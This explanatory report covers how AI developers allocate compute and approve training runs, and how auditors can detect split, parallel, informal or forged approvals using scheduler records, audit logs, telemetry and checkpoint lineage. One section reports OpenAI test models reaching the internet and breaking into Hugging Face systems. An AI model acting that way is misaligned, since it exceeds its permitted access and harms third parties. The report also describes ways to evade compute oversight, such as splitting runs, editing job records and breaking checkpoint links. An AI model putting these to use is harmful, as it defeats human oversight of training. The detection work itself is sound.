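# Detecting falsified compute-allocation and training-run approvals at AI developers

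## How AI developers allocate compute and approve training runs

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models on clusters of specialised chips, whose computing work is usually called compute. Chips are scarce, and a large training run can occupy thousands of them for weeks, so each company must decide who may use them and for what. A compute allocation is a decision to give a team or project a share of the developer's chips for a period. A run approval is a narrower decision that lets one particular training run start, within stated limits.

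The people who oversee training, such as a safety committee or an outside auditor, depend on compute-allocation and approval decisions to learn that a run exists. A falsified approval is a record or claim of approval that misstates who approved a run, what they approved, when, or on what authority. It can let a run go ahead without the scrutiny that the company's own rules require. A team can falsify an approval without forging a signature, and may do so because it is in a hurry and wants to skip a queue, even if the run itself has no harmful purpose.

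Outsiders know little about how AI developers approve compute allocations and training runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, acknowledges that much of its guidance rests on limited data and informal discussion with employees of AI companies. Public information about the companies comes from a share prospectus, a few interviews and reporters' anonymous sources, and it covers chips and money much more than approvals. Auditors and computer-security engineers have long experience with false approvals, but mostly in other industries. Some of the methods researchers have designed specifically for AI clusters are still only proposals.

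### From budget to bill

The records of a training run begin long before the run, when the developer buys computing capacity. Executives and the finance department decide how much to buy, and buying too much or too little can ruin the company. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, discussed this decision in a May 2026 podcast interview, Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao*. According to Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a machine transcript of the interview, compute takes up 30 to 40 per cent of his time. Anthropic models a range of demand scenarios over one to two years and works backwards from them to what it should buy.

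Anthropic's spending on compute is public, at least in outline. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, became public on 26 October 2026, and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports from the filing that compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.95 billion from January to June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it spent in the same months of 2025. The cost for all of 2025 was $7.3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal figure that Zvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

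Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates by subtraction how much of the $8.95 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and the outlet estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for those three uses combined. The filing does not break down that remainder. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. An outsider therefore cannot tell how much went to training, or to any single training run.

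At the allocation stage, Anthropic divides its pool of compute among model development, internal use, and customers, according to Rao. Each team explains what it would do with the chips, and participants then debate the return on investment. Rao says the company will not cut model development below a minimum allocation, even when customers suffer for it. The podcast's description mentions daily allocation meetings, and Rao adds that the company can change the division at fairly short notice.

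OpenAI reviewed its compute allocations less often, at least in 2024. Citing anonymous sources, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company reassessed its compute budget every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could request "flex" compute, meaning chips beyond their budget, and executives decided on those requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed refusals to the Superalignment team, the safety group to which OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its compute. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was also involved in the decisions. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has also described how the company divides chips between research and products and how a small team reassigns them.

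Google also has a formal allocation process, but co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides it to move computing power to projects he thinks important, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal (in a report also published by Hindustan Times as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*). Even star researchers can lose computing power to other projects. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, and less than two years later he told one of his teams that the company had cut the team's allocation in favour of another project.

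Much of this comes from unnamed sources, and the OpenAI material is old. Still, the accounts agree that chips often move between teams because someone senior wants them to. This matters to an auditor because a change in allocation with no approval form may be quite ordinary.

These accounts explain how teams get chips, but none describes how a team gets approval to train a particular model on them. Presumably a research manager can approve a small experiment while executives decide on a flagship run, but public sources do not confirm this.

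The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that is not a frontier developer, publishes the rules for its compute cluster, which outside researchers can use for work on machine-learning safety. A researcher first submits a project, and staff approve it for one or two four-month periods. The lead researcher may add up to four collaborators, and adding more requires staff approval. Anyone who uses the cluster for a project outside the approved directions faces suspension.

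CAIS does not cap the number of chips or GPU-hours a full project can use (a GPU-hour is one AI chip in use, or reserved, for one hour), but it limits each job to 48 hours. Researchers who need more time or higher priority must message the staff, who decide case by case. CAIS deals with grantees, while a company deals with employees under commercial pressure, so its rules may not resemble those at OpenAI or Anthropic. But they show that an honest institution can handle exceptions through chat, so an approval that exists only as a message is not suspicious for that reason alone.

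Once a run is approved, someone submits it to the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips and records who ran what, where and for how long. Most decisions about which job runs next, and on which machines, are automatic, but people set the priorities beforehand and can intervene. CAIS uses Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, which moves jobs that need many chips down the queue.

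Anthropic has built its own coordination layer to distribute work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. A single source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) says it also schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. Both practices make economic sense, but they make a training run harder to recognise from its pattern of compute use, because training may shrink or stop when customer demand is high, and successive stages of one model's training may run on different kinds of chip.

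Once a run starts, the cluster measures the compute it uses. No one grants or refuses anything at this stage, and the measurements are useful to an auditor because they don't depend on anyone's account of what they meant to do. The scheduler records the GPU-hours, and telemetry (automatic measurements of hardware, such as power draw, memory use and temperature) gives an idea of how hard the chips worked during them. Utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical peak that goes into the model's arithmetic, can vary widely. Parekh, in *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*, passes on a report that Colossus 1, a cluster belonging to Elon Musk's xAI, ran at 11 per cent utilisation while it trained the Grok models, against 40 per cent or more at other developers. These figures are second-hand, but if they are roughly right, the same number of GPU-hours can represent nearly four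 times as much training at one developer as at another.

The bill, which comes last, often will not reveal a run that the approvals left out, because a company may have to pay for chips whether it uses them or not. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined total of about $252 billion "regardless of actual usage", according to the Journal article that Zvi quotes. (Totals for all the company's commitments vary with what is counted, from the $567 billion in the title of Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, to the roughly $800 billion calculated by Tom's Hardware.) An unapproved run on chips paid for this way adds little or nothing to the invoice. It might surface indirectly if it crowded out other work and forced the company to buy short-term capacity, which Anthropic says usually costs more per unit. A run on separately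 rented chips is easier to find from the bills because it generates its own invoice.

### Why the size of a run matters

Overseers cannot review every job on a large cluster, so they need a rule for choosing which ones to examine. Legislators have chosen size, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers used to train a model. Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, and its provider must then notify the European Commission, among other duties. California's frontier-model law sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

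Erben and colleagues give mostly practical reasons for using compute. Models that take more compute to train tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and an outside party such as a cloud provider may be able to check it without seeing anything proprietary. Compute also tracks cost, so the duties fall on the companies best able to bear them. Erben and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. Better algorithms keep getting more capability out of less compute. Newer models also gain much of their ability from long reasoning at the time of use, or from training data that other models wrote, and it is unclear how much of that compute should count. Erben and colleagues still think compute is the best proxy available before deployment, but they would use it only to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models for scrutiny.

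The European threshold applies to cumulative compute, the total that went into a model across all runs. Erben and colleagues propose counting by default all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions allowed. A run can start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly or fully trained model, and the new model's total then includes all the compute that went into the old one. If an approval form records the size of the run but not its starting point, reviewers cannot tell from the form whether the model will exceed the threshold.

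One proposal is for developers to notify regulators when they commit resources to a training run, before pre-training starts. This is roughly when they allocate compute and approve the run. If regulators adopt this timing, the legal notice will be based on the internal approval. A false entry in that approval would then make the notice late or wrong, even if nobody in the legal department had lied.

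### An invented developer

A hypothetical developer with 100,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 has 100,000 × 24 × 30 = 72 million GPU-hours available in a 30-day month. The company requires a safety committee to approve any run above 1 million GPU-hours. If a team requests 5,000 chips for 30 days, its run would use 3.6 million GPU-hours, or 5 per cent of the month's capacity, and would need the committee's approval.

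To compare the run with the legal thresholds one has to convert GPU-hours into FLOP. An H100 has a theoretical peak of about 989 teraFLOP per second (989 × 10^12 operations) in the number format common in training. Suppose the team achieves 40 per cent of that. Thirty days are 2.592 million seconds, so the run amounts to

5,000 × 2.592 million × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

At the same rate, the other quantities in the story work out as follows.

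| Quantity | GPU-hours | FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Internal limit for committee approval | 1 million | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| The team's run | 3.6 million | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| EU threshold | 7.0 million | 10^25 |
| California threshold | 70 million | 10^26 |
| The whole cluster for a month | 72 million | 1.03 × 10^26 |

The run therefore needs the committee's approval but is below both legal thresholds. If the internal approval fails, no legal duty that depends on those thresholds will reveal the run. A second identical month of training from the final checkpoint would bring the model's total to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold.

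This calculation depends on the assumed utilisation of 40 per cent. At the 11 per cent that Parekh reports second-hand for Colossus 1, the same 3.6 million GPU-hours would yield only 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. An internal limit in GPU-hours therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of FLOP, the unit of the legal limit, and a team could make its run look small on paper by assuming a low utilisation in its request.

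The same number can also be estimated from the model. Erben and colleagues call this the parameter-based approach, and the calculation above the hardware-based approach. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, a token being a word or fragment of a word in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters would reach 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP after about 4.3 trillion tokens. If the two methods give very different answers for one declared run, the difference needs an explanation. Erben and colleagues list agreement between the methods among the possible ways to verify a declaration.

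The committee's rule works only if the limit applies to the run as a whole. Suppose that the invented developer, like CAIS, caps each job at 48 hours. The team's run then consists of 15 consecutive jobs, each starting from the last one's checkpoint and using 240,000 GPU-hours, so no single job comes near the limit of a million. To apply the limit to the whole run, someone has to know the run lineage, the chain of jobs and checkpoints that leads to the finished model.

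### Split, parallel, informal and forged approvals

The team has several ways to get its 3.6 million GPU-hours without going to the committee. Split authorisation covers one large run with several approvals, each too small to trigger review, such as four approvals of 900,000 GPU-hours in this case. Parallel authorisation is approval through a second channel that the people overseeing the first don't see, such as a product group's separate cloud account. Informal authorisation is approval given in speech or by message that nobody enters in the approval system. A forged approval is a record of a decision that the named approver never made, or a genuine record that someone has altered, for example by changing 900,000 to 3,600,000.

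A forged approval is always false. In the other three cases, a real person may have agreed, and whether the approval counts as falsified depends on whether the requests and records are accurate. Four approvals for four separate experiments are honest, but they are false if the requests presented parts of one run as unrelated work. A vice president's spoken approval is informal but not false until somebody misstates who gave it or when, by writing it up as a committee decision or backdating it to before the run began.

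Poor record-keeping leaves many of the same traces as falsification. An engineer may copy last month's job script and forget to change the project code, or a manager may approve a run verbally and not record it. Auditing standards distinguish fraud from error by intent, which logs do not record. Poor record-keeping also makes fraud easier to hide, because at a company where a third of approvals are already missing, someone can conceal a run by leaving it undocumented.

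An auditor can examine the pattern of errors. Careless errors tend to overstate the size of some runs and understate others, and many occur in projects that nobody would bother to conceal, whereas deliberate errors tend to help a run avoid review. If the committee had approved 3.4 million GPU-hours and the scheduler had recorded 3.6 million, the auditor would first ask about restarts after hardware failures. Four requests from one team in the same week, each for a tenth less than the limit, would be harder to explain innocently.

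## What cluster records and logs show

To compare an approval with the run it covers, an auditor needs evidence of what happened on the chips. Companies already collect a good deal of it, mostly to schedule jobs, debug crashes, control logins and pay suppliers. No single system records a whole run, and each has its own administrators and gaps.

The entries on scheduling and Kubernetes (an open-source system for starting and managing software across a cluster) in the table below follow the Slurm and Kubernetes documentation. The other entries describe common practice in corporate computing, because AI developers publish little about how they set up the rest. An auditor would need to check these other entries at each company.

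| Record | What it contains | Who can alter it | How long it usually lasts | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval tickets and their edit history | Request, decision, names, times, later changes | Requester and approver; the ticket system's administrators | Often years | Forged or backdated approvals; clusters of similar requests |
| Quota and reservation changes | Who raised a limit or set chips aside, for whom, when | Scheduler and database administrators | In Slurm, indefinitely unless the site sets a limit | Informal approvals; chips granted before the stated decision |
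| Scheduler accounting | User, project, chips and times for each job | Scheduler and database administrators; users for some comment fields | As above | Runs with no approval or above their limit; split approvals |
| Kubernetes audit log | Requests to create, change or delete workloads | Cluster administrators, who also choose what it covers | As administrators set it, by age, number or size of files | Work started outside the usual scheduler |
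| Identity and login records | Who signed in, when, from which device | IT or security administrators | Often one to several months | Forged approvals made from another person's account |
| Experiment trackers | Settings, code version, progress of training | Usually the researchers themselves | Until someone deletes them | Split approvals; misdescribed experiments |
| Checkpoint writes and dataset reads | Which job saved or loaded which files | Storage administrators, who may have to switch logging on | Often weeks or months | Split approvals; a false starting point |
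| Hardware telemetry | Power draw, memory use and temperature of each chip | Cluster operations staff | Detailed readings for days or weeks, averages for longer | Work on chips that the scheduler lists as idle |
| Cloud invoices | Capacity the provider charged for | The provider; the customer can alter only its own copy | Years, for tax and accounting | Parallel authorisation on separately rented chips |
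| Facility power | Electricity use of a building or hall | Site operator or utility | Billing totals for years | Large use that is missing from the other records |

Most of these systems don't record informal authorisation. A reviewer would find that a job ran or a limit rose, with no ticket explaining why. At CAIS, staff grant longer runs by message, so a job with a time limit above 48 hours would look like an exception in Slurm, and the explanation would be in a chat.

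### What the scheduler keeps

The scheduler's records are usually the best place to start, because they connect a person to a quantity of compute. SchedMD, which maintains the Slurm scheduler, lists more than a hundred fields in its manual page for `sacct`, the command that displays job records. An approval check needs about a dozen. `User` and `Account` identify who ran the job and under which project. `Submit`, `Start`, `End` and `Elapsed` give the times, `AllocTRES` lists the resources the job received, and `SubmitLine` contains the full command that launched it.

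Multiplying the number of GPUs by the elapsed time gives GPU-hours, but only if the record includes GPUs. Slurm does not track them by default, according to SchedMD's manual for its administrative tool, *sacctmgr*. If nobody has changed that setting, an auditor has to find out how many GPUs each machine listed in `NodeList` holds. The `CPUTime` field can't be used instead because it counts only CPUs.

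The command's defaults can mislead an auditor too. Unless told otherwise, it searches only the local cluster, and only from midnight of the current day. If Slurm has put an interrupted job back in the queue, the output shows only the latest attempt. Suppose one of the invented team's 5,000-chip jobs crashes after 20 hours and then runs again for 48. The default output would show 240,000 GPU-hours and leave out the 100,000 from the first attempt.

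Slurm administrators can alter some of this evidence by using the administrative tool to change the resources recorded for a finished job. SchedMD warns in the manual that the original value is then lost. But the manual also omits this field from its list of the only ones that anyone can modify after a job ends, so an auditor should test the site's own version. Changing the record of one 48-hour job from 5,000 GPUs to 3,000 would remove 96,000 GPU-hours. `NodeList` would still show all 625 eight-GPU machines, unless the same person could also edit the underlying database.

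To share the cluster fairly and enforce limits, Slurm keeps a running total of each account's usage. Administrators can also reset this total to zero, and depending on the settings, it may decay over time. So an auditor who wants to know how much a team has used should add up the job records instead.

Slurm keeps a separate log of changes to accounts and limits, with the time of each change, the action and who made it. An auditor can compare these entries with the approval tickets. If an administrator raised a team's limit on 1 June but the approval is dated 3 June, the administrator acted before the formal decision, perhaps on a spoken promise. The manual describes this log as covering clusters, resources, accounts, associations "etc.", so it is unclear whether an edit to a finished job would appear there.

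Reservations are useful for a similar reason. A reservation sets machines aside for particular accounts for a fixed period, and Slurm records the machines, dates and accounts. If a team asked for four small, unrelated experiments and someone had reserved 625 machines for the team for a month, the auditor would want to know why.

By default, Slurm keeps records of jobs, reservations and account changes indefinitely, according to SchedMD's database settings manual, *slurmdbd.conf*. If a site sets a limit, Slurm deletes older records, and it archives them first only if the site has turned archiving on. In *can't lengthen my jobs log*, a post to a Slurm mailing list, John (2020) gave his limits as twelve months for jobs and account changes and one month for reservations, but asked for help because his job records were disappearing after about a day.

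A site can also store the script that each job ran, which is better evidence of the job's purpose than its name. These scripts take up a lot of space, and Ole (2025), in *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table*, had heard from other sites that storing them could make a database upgrade take many hours. SchedMD replied that Slurm deleted scripts on the same schedule as job records. Ole explains in *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05* that sites can delete scripts earlier since version 26.05, so a missing script may have been routinely deleted.

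### Kubernetes, logins and storage

Slurm's records don't cover work started through another system. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 security incident, for example, mentions a managed Kubernetes service among the company's internal systems. Kubernetes can log every request to start, change or stop a workload, along with the user and time. But according to the project's *Auditing* documentation, it logs none of these requests unless an administrator supplies a policy file.

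The policy file also determines how much detail the log contains. At the Metadata level, an event includes the user and the action but not the request body, where the number of chips would normally appear. Kubernetes applies the first rule that matches, so one rule near the top of the file can exclude a user or a type of workload from the log. An auditor therefore needs the policy file and its past versions as well as the log.

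Gaps in a Kubernetes audit log can have innocent causes. Kubernetes can send events to another system in batches, and it drops events that arrive too fast for its buffer, which holds 10,000 by default. It also counts events lost to export errors, and an auditor can check that count before treating a gap as suspicious. Even a complete log covers only requests to Kubernetes, not the programs inside a container, as the GoLinuxCloud tutorial *Kubernetes Audit Logging with Policy Examples* points out. An engineer with access to a running container could start one training script after another in it without making a new request.

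Login records are most useful for detecting forged approvals. If a ticket shows that the committee's chair approved a run at 14:10, the chair's account should have been active then, from a device the chair uses. A login to that account from the requester's laptop would need explaining. The lack of a recent login is weaker evidence, because many systems keep users signed in for days and some chairs let an assistant enter approvals for them.

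Storage logs can show that one job loaded a checkpoint saved by another, even when the two were approved as unrelated. Legitimate experiments often share a starting checkpoint, so such a link is only a reason to look at the requests again. Experiment trackers can show the same connection, for example when the training loss in one run starts exactly where it ended in another, but researchers can often rename or delete their own entries.

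Telemetry can contradict the scheduler's records. If the scheduler lists a group of machines as idle while their chips draw close to full power, someone is running work outside the scheduler. Some researchers also train classifiers to infer from telemetry what kind of work a chip is doing.

Electricity use for a whole site is much cruder evidence. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so the invented team's 5,000 chips would draw at most 3.5 megawatts, compared with 70 megawatts for all 100,000 chips, not counting cooling and other equipment. If other jobs would have used those chips anyway, the total barely changes. Site meter readings may show that a company's declared total is too low, but they can't identify the missing run.

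### Why it matters who holds a record

Agreement between the scheduler's records, the Kubernetes log and the telemetry proves little if one administrator controls them, because an administrator who is helping a team hide a run can make all three agree. If a cloud provider holds the invoice, the security team holds the login records and the site operator holds the power readings, the team must also corrupt or deceive each of those parties and keep the false figures consistent with each other.

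As an illustration, assume that each administrator has a 1 in 10 chance of being corrupted. The chance that three records are all compromised is then 1 in 10 if one administrator controls them, and 1 in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if three independent administrators control one each. Administrators at the same company are not fully independent, because a chief executive may be able to instruct all three, so the true figure lies somewhere in between. An outside supplier is harder to instruct and usually has a commercial reason to bill for everything the customer used, although its invoice is less informative if the customer pays for fixed capacity.

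Separate measurement matters as well as separate custody. A dashboard that copies its numbers from the scheduler adds no evidence, because any error in the scheduler's database will appear on the dashboard too. Telemetry comes from the chips themselves, so it can reveal an accidental error in the scheduler's count even when the same administrator controls both records. It is much less reliable if that administrator is hiding something.

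A company can make its log records somewhat independent of the cluster administrator by quickly copying them to a system the administrator doesn't control. Kubernetes can send its audit events to a service that a different team runs, and Slurm can log the address, user and type of every request that its accounting database receives. If the administrator alters the original after it has been copied, the two versions will no longer match. Hash chains and digital signatures can protect the copy itself.

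### The log that Dean and Larsen propose

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) proposes that each AI company keep one database covering all its compute. The database would be the first step of a scheme in which companies total their compute by purpose, publish the result and have an outside auditor verify it.

Every entry would include the GPU-hours, the chip type, the time, the type of work and the person or key responsible. The other fields would depend on the type of work. Entries for research and development, which includes training, would list the code and datasets, and would point to the AI agent that started the job and to any jobs or agents it started in turn. Entries for answering user requests would list the model, the tokens processed and the transcript, though the transcript would be left out if the user has an agreement that forbids keeping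 one. Entries for a company's internal use of its models would also point to any research jobs those models launched, and entries for monitoring software would point to the workloads it monitors.

When a coding agent submits a training run, Slurm's `User` field records the account the agent used, which may be shared and so may not show who was responsible for the job. With a pointer to the agent, an auditor can look up the agent's entry, find the key it ran under and, if the company kept the transcript, read the instructions it received. The auditor then knows whom to ask about the approval.

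Pointers also make it harder to remove a job without leaving a trace. A research job's entry identifies the agent that launched it, and the agent's entry lists the jobs it launched. If someone deletes a job's entry, the agent's entry still lists that job. If one program started all 15 of the invented team's jobs, its pointers would link them even if each had a different project code.

The log lacks two fields that would help detect false approvals. Dean and Larsen leave the model field empty for research and development, so an entry for a training run need not identify the checkpoint from which it started. The pointers record who launched what, so if two engineers separately continue training the same model, no pointer has to connect their jobs. The log also has no field for an approval number. These gaps are unsurprising because the log is meant to measure how a company divides its compute.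 A company could add both fields.

### Keeping logs and reading them

A company can hold the evidence it needs and still take a long time to understand it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, its models had found a way onto the public internet by 26 May. The outside access that led to the intrusion began on 8 July, and the intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff investigated an internal test, and on 20 July they found evidence connecting the test to the intrusion.

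Tom's Hardware reports the delay in its headline, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. A law-firm article on Mondaq also gives roughly ten days, counting from about 9 July, and reports that staff found the evidence in system logs. By the dates in OpenAI's report, the delay was twelve days from 8 July, or nine from the start of the intrusion.

OpenAI received relevant alerts on 27 June and 5 July, before the intrusion began. After the first, responders traced the activity to the test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After the second, responders took further action, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the full significance of what was happening. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these early signals could have led to a faster response.

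Staff made the connection by comparing two companies' records. They found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and its investigators had independently found the name of an OpenAI server.

This was a security test and involved no false approval. An unapproved training run might well take longer to notice, because no outside victim would be investigating it. OpenAI now has automated monitors that aim to notify staff within 30 minutes. It estimates that its current system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, though that estimate benefits from hindsight. For approvals, a much simpler program could run every night and list each large job that has no matching ticket.

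### One job record and its approval

Whoever writes such a program has to specify which fields to compare. Suppose a manager granted the invented team approval number 1182 on 29 May. It allows an engineer, Ortiz, to use up to 5,000 chips and 900,000 GPU-hours at high priority between 1 and 30 June to train a model from scratch for the "data-mix" project. The table shows part of the Slurm record for the team's fourth 48-hour job.

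| Slurm field | Value in the record | What the approval should match |
|---|---|---|
| `User` | ortiz | The person it authorises |
| `Account` | data-mix | The project |
| `Submit` | 7 June, 08:50 | A decision made before this time |
| `Start`, `End` | 7 June, 09:00; 9 June, 09:00 | The approved period |
| `AllocTRES` | 5,000 GPUs | The maximum number of chips |
| `Elapsed` | 48 hours | The GPU-hours still available |
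| `QOS` | high | The priority it grants |
| `SubmitLine` | Command to resume from job 3's checkpoint | A run that includes job 3 |
| `AdminComment` | 1182 | The approval number |
| `Restarts` | 0 | None; helps to explain an overrun |
| `NodeList` | 625 machines | None; compare with telemetry |

The approval number is in `AdminComment` because only an administrator can set that field. Users can change the ordinary `Comment` on their own jobs, even after the jobs finish, so they could have added a number there later. Slurm resets the `Submit` time when a job goes back in the queue, so a job submitted before the approval can appear to have come after it. The auditor has to ask for the duplicate records to see the original time.

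Most fields match, but the GPU-hours do not. The first three jobs used 720,000 and this one used 240,000, for a total of 960,000, about 7 per cent more than the manager approved. The overrun appears only when someone adds up the jobs. Restarts after hardware failures could account for an overrun this large. This job had no restarts, so the auditor would check the other three before asking Ortiz.

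A forged ticket could also match every field, because the job record doesn't show whether the manager made the decision. The record is more useful for identifying later jobs that continue the run. If a fifth job appears under a different approval, for a supposedly separate experiment, but its command resumes training from the fourth job's checkpoint, the two approvals probably cover parts of one run.

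## Training runs split across several approvals

An auditor who suspects that two jobs are parts of the same training run can compare their checkpoints by hand. On a cluster that runs thousands of jobs a day, a program has to find the pairs to compare. Approval numbers won't help find them, because every part of a split run may have a valid approval.

A team can split a run in sequence, with each job continuing from the previous job's checkpoint. It can also split the run in parallel, with several jobs training copies of one model and sharing parameter updates. Each of the hypothetical team's four approvals is for 900,000 GPU-hours, just under the limit of 1 million. That would cover 5,000 chips for 180 hours if the jobs ran in sequence, or 1,250 chips for the full 30 days if they ran in parallel.

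### Compute structuring at cloud providers

The closest research concerns customers who rent chips from cloud companies and try to stay below a legal threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this "compute structuring", after the practice of breaking up a large bank transaction to avoid a reporting rule. They argue that cloud providers could detect it, mostly with measurements the providers already collect.

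The argument depends on four assumptions. The first is that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier training run. The second is that each provider verifies its customers' identities and records the hardware they use, for how long, and how much data moves between machines and in and out of the cluster. The third is that providers share reports of large workloads with each other or with a regulator, which they so far do only in part. The fourth is that developers want to train a frontier model within about 18 months, so Seferis and Fist would count it as a success to make an evader take three years or more.

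The provider first measures each workload's total operations, its operations per second and the speed of the connections between its machines. It classes a workload that exceeds the thresholds for all three as training, and one that exceeds only one or two as potential training. The threshold for total operations has to be far below the legal one, because each piece of a split run uses fewer operations than the whole run. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24.

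The provider then adds up all of one customer's possible training workloads that ran one after another. It does the same for workloads that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and for combinations of the two. It marks the customer for inspection if any total reaches the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is enough to train a frontier model within three or four years.

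Seferis and Fist did not test this on real or simulated workloads, so nobody knows how many split runs it would catch or how many honest customers it would flag. They argue from how training works. Cutting a run into consecutive pieces changes neither its total compute nor its speed. Copies of a model that train in parallel normally exchange an amount of data roughly equal to the model's size after every step, which is easy to detect.

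Detection is less certain when the copies train side by side, because newer methods let them train separately for many steps between exchanges. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut the traffic about 500-fold, but these used models of at most a billion parameters and only four servers of eight chips each. They expect the traffic at frontier scale to be detectable even after a thousandfold reduction.

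*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) is more pessimistic. It estimates that a run above 10^25 FLOP would generate less than 40 megabits per second of traffic at each site of up to 16 H100-class chips. That is at most 432 gigabytes a day, about what a few dozen people streaming high-definition video might use. Encryption hides the content, so a monitor could examine only the traffic's volume and route.

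The method also depends on the provider being able to recognise training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) warns that the method fails if customers can disguise training as other work.

Split runs are in some ways easier to detect when a company checks its own cluster. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) describes detection within a single provider as "relatively straightforward", because the provider can see all its own infrastructure, and detection across several providers as much harder. A company can also read its own code, datasets and checkpoints, which cloud providers don't inspect in order to protect customers' privacy. If the company rents from several clouds, it first has to combine their job records.

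Grouping workloads by customer doesn't work inside a company, because the company is the only customer. The invented developer's 100,000 chips use 1 million GPU-hours in ten hours, so adding up all its training would set off the alarm twice a day. Grouping by employee or project is little better, since a team that splits a run can also spread it over several names and project codes. The speed test fails too, because 1 million GPU-hours over three years is only 38 chips running continuously, and almost any research team uses more than that.

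### Adding up a run by its lineage

A company can instead group jobs by the checkpoints and updates that pass between them. The grouping itself is a standard graph algorithm, but its use for checking training approvals is only a proposal. It would work as follows:

1. List every training job on every cluster, with its GPU-hours (including interrupted attempts), its approval number and the files it read and wrote.
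2. Treat each job as a point, and link two points if one job read the other's checkpoint or if the two exchanged training updates.
3. Start from any job and follow its links, then the links of the jobs found that way, until no new jobs turn up. These jobs form one group. Repeat with the jobs that are left.
4. Add up the GPU-hours in each group and compare the total with the approval limit.

If job j in group G used g_j chips for t_j hours, the group's total is

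H(G) = Σ g_j × t_j, summed over all jobs j in G.

The program flags the group if H(G) is above 1 million and the committee has not approved the run as a whole.

Suppose the hypothetical team splits its run into consecutive parts, one under each approval. Each part consists of three 48-hour jobs, the longest the cluster allows, and one 36-hour job.

| Approval | Stated purpose | Jobs | Starting checkpoint | GPU-hours | Running total |
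|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Data-mixture test | 1–4 | None | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| B | Learning-rate study | 5–8 | Job 4 | 900,000 | 1,800,000 |
| C | Long-document test | 9–12 | Job 8 | 900,000 | 2,700,000 |
| D | Stability test | 13–16 | Job 12 | 900,000 | 3,600,000 |

Each approval is below the limit, but the checkpoints link all 16 jobs into one group of 3.6 million GPU-hours. The team uses 120,000 GPU-hours a day, so a nightly check of the group's total would flag it on the ninth day, with about 70 per cent of the run still to come. If the program added up approved GPU-hours instead of used ones, it could stop job 5 on the eighth day, as soon as that job loaded job 4's checkpoint.

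The program has to include small jobs. If it ignored any job under 10,000 GPU-hours, a team that knew this could run 400 jobs of 9,000 GPU-hours each.

An engineer can also break the link between two runs by copying a checkpoint to a new folder under a new name. A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, will match the copy to the original unless someone trains the model for one more step before saving it again. In that case the auditor can compare the models' parameters. A model that resumes from a checkpoint starts out with almost the same parameters, whereas the parameters of two models trained from different random starting points barely correlate.

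To detect a side-by-side split, the program needs records of network connections between jobs, or of shared files if the jobs exchange updates that way. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if a developer trained parts of a model almost independently and combined them afterwards, because there would be little traffic to measure. Lineage records would still expose such a run when a job read all the parts' checkpoints to combine them, but by then the team would have already used the compute.

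*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it is training, and that outside inspectors examine a sample of chips. According to a proof in the paper, spreading a forbidden run over more chips for less time each cannot reduce the chance that the sample contains a snapshot from that run, whether the chips work at once or in turn. The inspectors would still have to work out that snapshots from several small jobs belong to one large run.

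### Innocent links and innocent totals

Many linked groups will exceed the limit for innocent reasons. For example, a run approved for 950,000 GPU-hours would use 1.05 million if hardware failures forced it to repeat 20 hours of work on 5,000 chips.

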